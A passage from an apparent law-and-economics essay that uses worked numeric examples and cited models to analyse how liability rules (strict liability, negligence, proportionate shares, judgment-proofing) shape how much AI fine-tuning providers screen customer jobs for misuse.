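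A higher price keeps harmful firms out only if they value the service less than honest firms do, and fraudsters usually value it more. A firm that hopes to steal $200,000 and expects strong screening to stop it four times out of five still has an expected gain of $40,000, so an $82 surcharge won't deter it. A nonrefundable fee large enough to deter it would drive away nearly every honest customer, so the provider has to rely mostly on screening.

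Hua and Spier also find that the platform should sometimes pay less than the full loss. Suppose a harmful firm gains $50 and always causes a $100 loss, while a safe firm gains $20 and has a 10% chance of causing the same loss. Neither can pay damages. The platform charges $20, the most a safe firm will pay, so the harmful firm keeps $30. Blocking the harmful firm eliminates that $30 gain, but the platform ignores this when it decides how much to audit. If it had to pay the full $100, it would audit too much, so they calculate that it should pay $70.

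That deduction is reasonable for a business whose product is useful but dangerous. It is a poor fit for the debt-collection firm, whose gain is money taken from its victims. A legislator who gives such gains no weight would make the platform pay the full $100.

A fine-tuning provider can still over-screen, because it ignores the part of a mistaken block's cost that falls on the customer. In the fine-tuning example, that part is $1,600 of the $2,000. In Hua and Spier's main model, by contrast, the platform's price takes the whole of a safe firm's gain, so blocking that firm by mistake mostly hurts the platform. Hua and Spier therefore find that mistaken blocks are a reason for more liability, if anything.

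Suppose the provider could buy a third level of screening for $5 million, which stops 90 percent of harmful jobs but wrongly blocks 2,000 honest ones. Under strict liability, the provider would prefer this level because it costs the provider $7.8 million in total, compared with $8.2 million for strong screening. But customers would lose another $3.2 million, bringing the combined cost to $11.0 million, compared with $9.0 million for strong screening. Under a negligence rule that requires only strong screening, the provider would have no reason to buy the third level, which would cost it $5.8 million and save it nothing.

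Providers won't accept this kind of liability voluntarily, as their contracts suggest. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023), another model of online marketplaces, finds that a platform free to choose takes on no liability, because liability would weaken its sellers' efforts to make safe products. Forcing the platform to take some liability can help or hurt consumers, and is less likely to help if sellers can't pay damages. But if the platform can screen out such sellers, liability encourages it to do so, and consumers gain more. The case for provider liability therefore depends a good deal on whether screening works. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) cites AI monitoring as one reason to update the older economic arguments about platforms.

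### When each company owes only its share

How courts divide a loss between several wrongdoers affects how careful each of them is. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, imagine two firms that dump waste at the same landfill, where each extra barrel does more damage than the last. If both firms can pay and the law requires reasonable care, joint and several liability leads both to dump the right amount. A firm that exceeds the limit while the other obeys it pays for all the extra damage.

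If each firm owes only its own share, being careless costs a firm less, because it pays for only part of the extra damage it causes. The rest counts as the careful firm's share, and the victim can't recover it because that firm did nothing wrong.

In the fine-tuning example, if a negligent provider owes 20 percent of the damages, it pays $4.2 million for strong screening, $3.04 million for basic screening including its share of the damages, or $4.0 million for none. The provider therefore spends least by deliberately choosing basic screening, even though that is negligent, and paying damages when it loses in court. The AI LEAD Act could have this effect even though it requires reasonable care, because it seems to make each company pay only for the portion of the harm it caused.

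Joint and several liability avoids this problem as long as the provider has enough money. Kornhauser and Revesz show that one firm's insolvency can otherwise cause another's, which they call a "domino" effect. A solvent firm that must cover an insolvent firm's share may owe more than it can pay, and it then behaves as if it had nothing to lose.

Suppose the provider runs its fine-tuning service through a subsidiary that passes its profits to the parent company and never holds more than $6 million. If courts can't make the parent pay, the business can lose at most $6 million.

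| Most the subsidiary can lose, in millions of dollars | No screening | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all losses | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Strict liability for a 20 percent share | 4.0 | 3.04 | 5.0 |
| Negligence, liable for all losses | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Under full strict liability, the subsidiary loses everything whether or not it screens, so it gains nothing by screening. Cutting its liability to 20 percent leads it to buy basic screening. Negligence works best, because the subsidiary can spend $4.2 million to meet the standard and keep the remaining $1.8 million. Shavell's 1986 paper finds more generally that injurers with limited money start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

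Other economists dispute how far this advantage goes. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as screening does, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. The first row of the table shows what may be the reason: the subsidiary loses $6 million anyway, so any money it spends on screening comes out of what the victims would have collected. A small additional reason to screen, such as its reputation, could then be enough to make it do so.

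Companies can also limit how much victims can collect from them. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, show that an entrepreneur who needs outside money will take on too much senior debt, which lenders can collect before accident victims are paid. A fine-tuning provider could do the same or use a subsidiary with few assets, like the one above. A rule that makes providers liable therefore needs to ensure that they can pay, for example by requiring minimum assets or insurance.

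### When both companies could prevent the harm

An honest customer can also prevent some harm by testing its model and checking what the model writes, though the analysis so far has assumed that only the provider can prevent any. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this situation, using the example of a professional, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but users can't see how much it spends. The user can pay to check an answer, but checks catch only some false answers. Undetected mistakes hurt a third party.

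If the user is liable, the user checks whenever a check is worth the cost, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because buyers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the user may check too little or too much, or even avoid treatments worth trying. If neither is liable, both problems occur.

The developer's incentive also depends on what it expects the user to do. Let *q* be the chance that the treatment is dangerous, *H* the harm it then causes, and *m* the chance that a check exposes a false answer. The benefit to a liable developer from a small improvement in accuracy is proportional to

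*qH* / 2 if the user doesn't check, and (1 − *m*)*qH* / 2 if the user does.

With the values from one illustration by De Chiara and colleagues (*q* = 0.3, *H* = 20 and *m* = 0.8), these come to 3 and 0.6, so a diligent user removes four-fifths of the developer's incentive to improve the system.

The paper concludes that making the user liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it leads the user to check the system when checking is needed. Once the system is accurate enough that users needn't check it, the developer should be liable, so the best rule can change as the technology improves. Splitting the liability gives each company some incentive to spend on defenses, but raising one company's share lowers the other's.

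This analysis fits an honest business whose harmless data weakened its model fairly well. The provider's hidden investment would be whatever it does to preserve the model's refusals during training. The analysis doesn't fit the debt-collection firm, which wanted the harm, and it assumes that whoever is liable can pay. Under the same analysis, making users liable would be enough if they could see how accurate the system was, because a developer with a better system could charge more for it. Publishing test results for a provider's defenses might therefore give the provider some of the same incentive as liability, at least for customers who can pay for their mistakes.

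Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards instead of damages. In their model, a developer builds some safety into a general model, and a company that fine-tunes it can add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly and every cost and revenue factor equals 1, their formulas give these results:

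| Standard | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| The fine-tuner must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| The developer must reach 0.5 and the fine-tuner 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak safety standard that applies only to the fine-tuner makes the product less safe than no standard. The developer stops contributing because it knows the fine-tuner must reach a safety level of 0.38 even without help. Standards for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Without standards for both, each would gain by doing less than it had agreed to do.

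The theoretical model leaves out the main danger in hosted fine-tuning because it assumes that the fine-tuner can only make an AI model safer. Real customers often make models less safe without meaning to. The theoretical model is still a good reason to be suspicious of a law that copies today's contracts by placing nearly every duty on the customer. But Williams and colleagues warn that rules aimed only at the original developer could leave a regulator unable to step in directly when the developer's precautions fail.

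### Less certain courts and quieter victims

The first example assumed that every victim finds the provider and that courts always recognize good screening, but neither is likely. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses because some can't trace the model or don't sue, the provider behaves as if it had a 25 percent share. It then buys only basic screening under both negligence and strict liability. Strong screening saves the provider money only if victims recover at least about 32 percent of their losses under negligence, or 53 percent under strict liability.

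Negligence gives the provider a stronger incentive to screen in this example, but that may not be true in general. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) challenges the usual view that negligence preserves incentives better than strict liability when injurers can't pay or victims are reluctant to sue. Records that link a message to a model would help individual victims and could also improve screening. If they raised recovery under strict liability from 25 to 60 percent, the provider in this example would switch from basic to strong screening.

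An uncertain standard can lead a provider to spend too little or too much on screening. Suppose all victims sue, but the provider thinks a jury will find basic screening careless 30 percent of the time. It then expects to pay $4.04 million with basic screening and $4.2 million with strong screening, so it stays with basic. Suppose instead it thinks juries will find strong screening careless 60 percent of the time and the third level 10 percent of the time. It then expects to pay $6.6 million with strong screening and $6.0 million with the third level, so it chooses the third level and blocks 2,000 honest customers to protect itself. Clear published standards would help in both cases.

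Penalties for screening do more damage under a knowledge rule than under negligence. Even if a knowledge rule protects good-faith reviewers, basic screening still costs the provider $1.04 million, while not screening costs nothing. Under negligence, not screening costs $20 million. A good-faith rule therefore works best alongside a duty to screen.

A provider might also screen to protect its reputation. Without any liability, basic screening would pay for itself only if each fraud cost the provider more than $20,800 in lost business, the profit on 52 jobs at $400 each. Strong screening would require a loss of more than about $105,000 per fraud, the profit on 263 jobs. A widely reported scandal could easily cost that much, but an ordinary fraud probably wouldn't, since most victims never learn which company ran the model.

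### Customers who leave for open weights

Screening helps victims only if a customer that fails it doesn't do the same thing elsewhere. Some will download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves. The first table's totals change as more of the blocked customers succeed that way:

| Share of blocked harmful customers who cause the same harm elsewhere | No screening | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
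| None | $20.0 million | $11.2 million | $9.0 million |
| A quarter | $20.0 million | $13.7 million | $13.0 million |
| Half | $20.0 million | $16.2 million | $17.0 million |
| All | $20.0 million | $21.2 million | $25.0 million |

Strong screening is best if fewer than about 37 percent of blocked fraudsters succeed elsewhere. Above that, basic screening is better, and if nearly all of them succeed, any screening costs more than it saves. The provider has no reason to consider this, since it doesn't pay for harm done with someone else's model. Under full strict liability or a strong negligence standard, it would keep buying strong screening even when that only moved the fraud elsewhere.

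The true share is unknown, and it will rise as services make open-weight models easier to fine-tune. A fraudster who moves to another hosted service is a smaller problem for the law, because the same rule can apply to that service.

Honest customers may leave too, which is a problem for Shavell's argument for strict liability because it depends on prices that reflect the harm each choice causes. If a hosted service must compensate its customers' victims and the maker of an open-weight model doesn't, the hosted service looks more expensive than it really is. In the original example, the difference is $82 a job. That is too little to make a small business buy computers and hire engineers, though a company that runs thousands of jobs might consider it. If harmful jobs cost ten times as much, the difference could reach $442.

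A customer that moves to an open-weight model for this reason may make the public less safe, because the hosted provider's checks no longer apply. Strict liability for hosted services is therefore harder to defend while open-weight makers owe nothing for similar harm. Negligence has the same problem, but the hosted provider's cost stays at $42 a job in both examples because the provider doesn't pay for harm that strong screening misses.

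### What providers have done so far

The closest real example is the Hangzhou platform, which acted against Ultraman models only after the rights holder sued. This fits the theory, but the lawsuit also drew the platform's attention to the problem, and the Shanghai platform acted without waiting for a lawsuit. One company's reaction can't show how much a rule changes spending.

In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if they were sued over material its AI software had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to preventing copyright infringement, since it will pay for any failures. That is plausible, but the promise alone doesn't show that Microsoft spent more on prevention. Microsoft could also have decided that the lawsuits would cost little compared with the extra sales.

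Other evidence is less direct. The experiment in which X acted only on copyright complaints concerned a social network, and Lerner's study of cloud computing measured investment, not precautions. OpenAI gave other reasons for closing its fine-tuning service.

A better test would compare providers' defenses before and after a change in the law, in places that the change does and doesn't affect. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that enter the market after December 8, 2026, could make this possible. Researchers could submit the same harmful and harmless training files to services in Europe and the United States, then repeat the test a year later. The harmful files would need to be ones that could lead to physical or psychological injury, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a provider tightened its checks worldwide, the test would show no difference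 between the two places.
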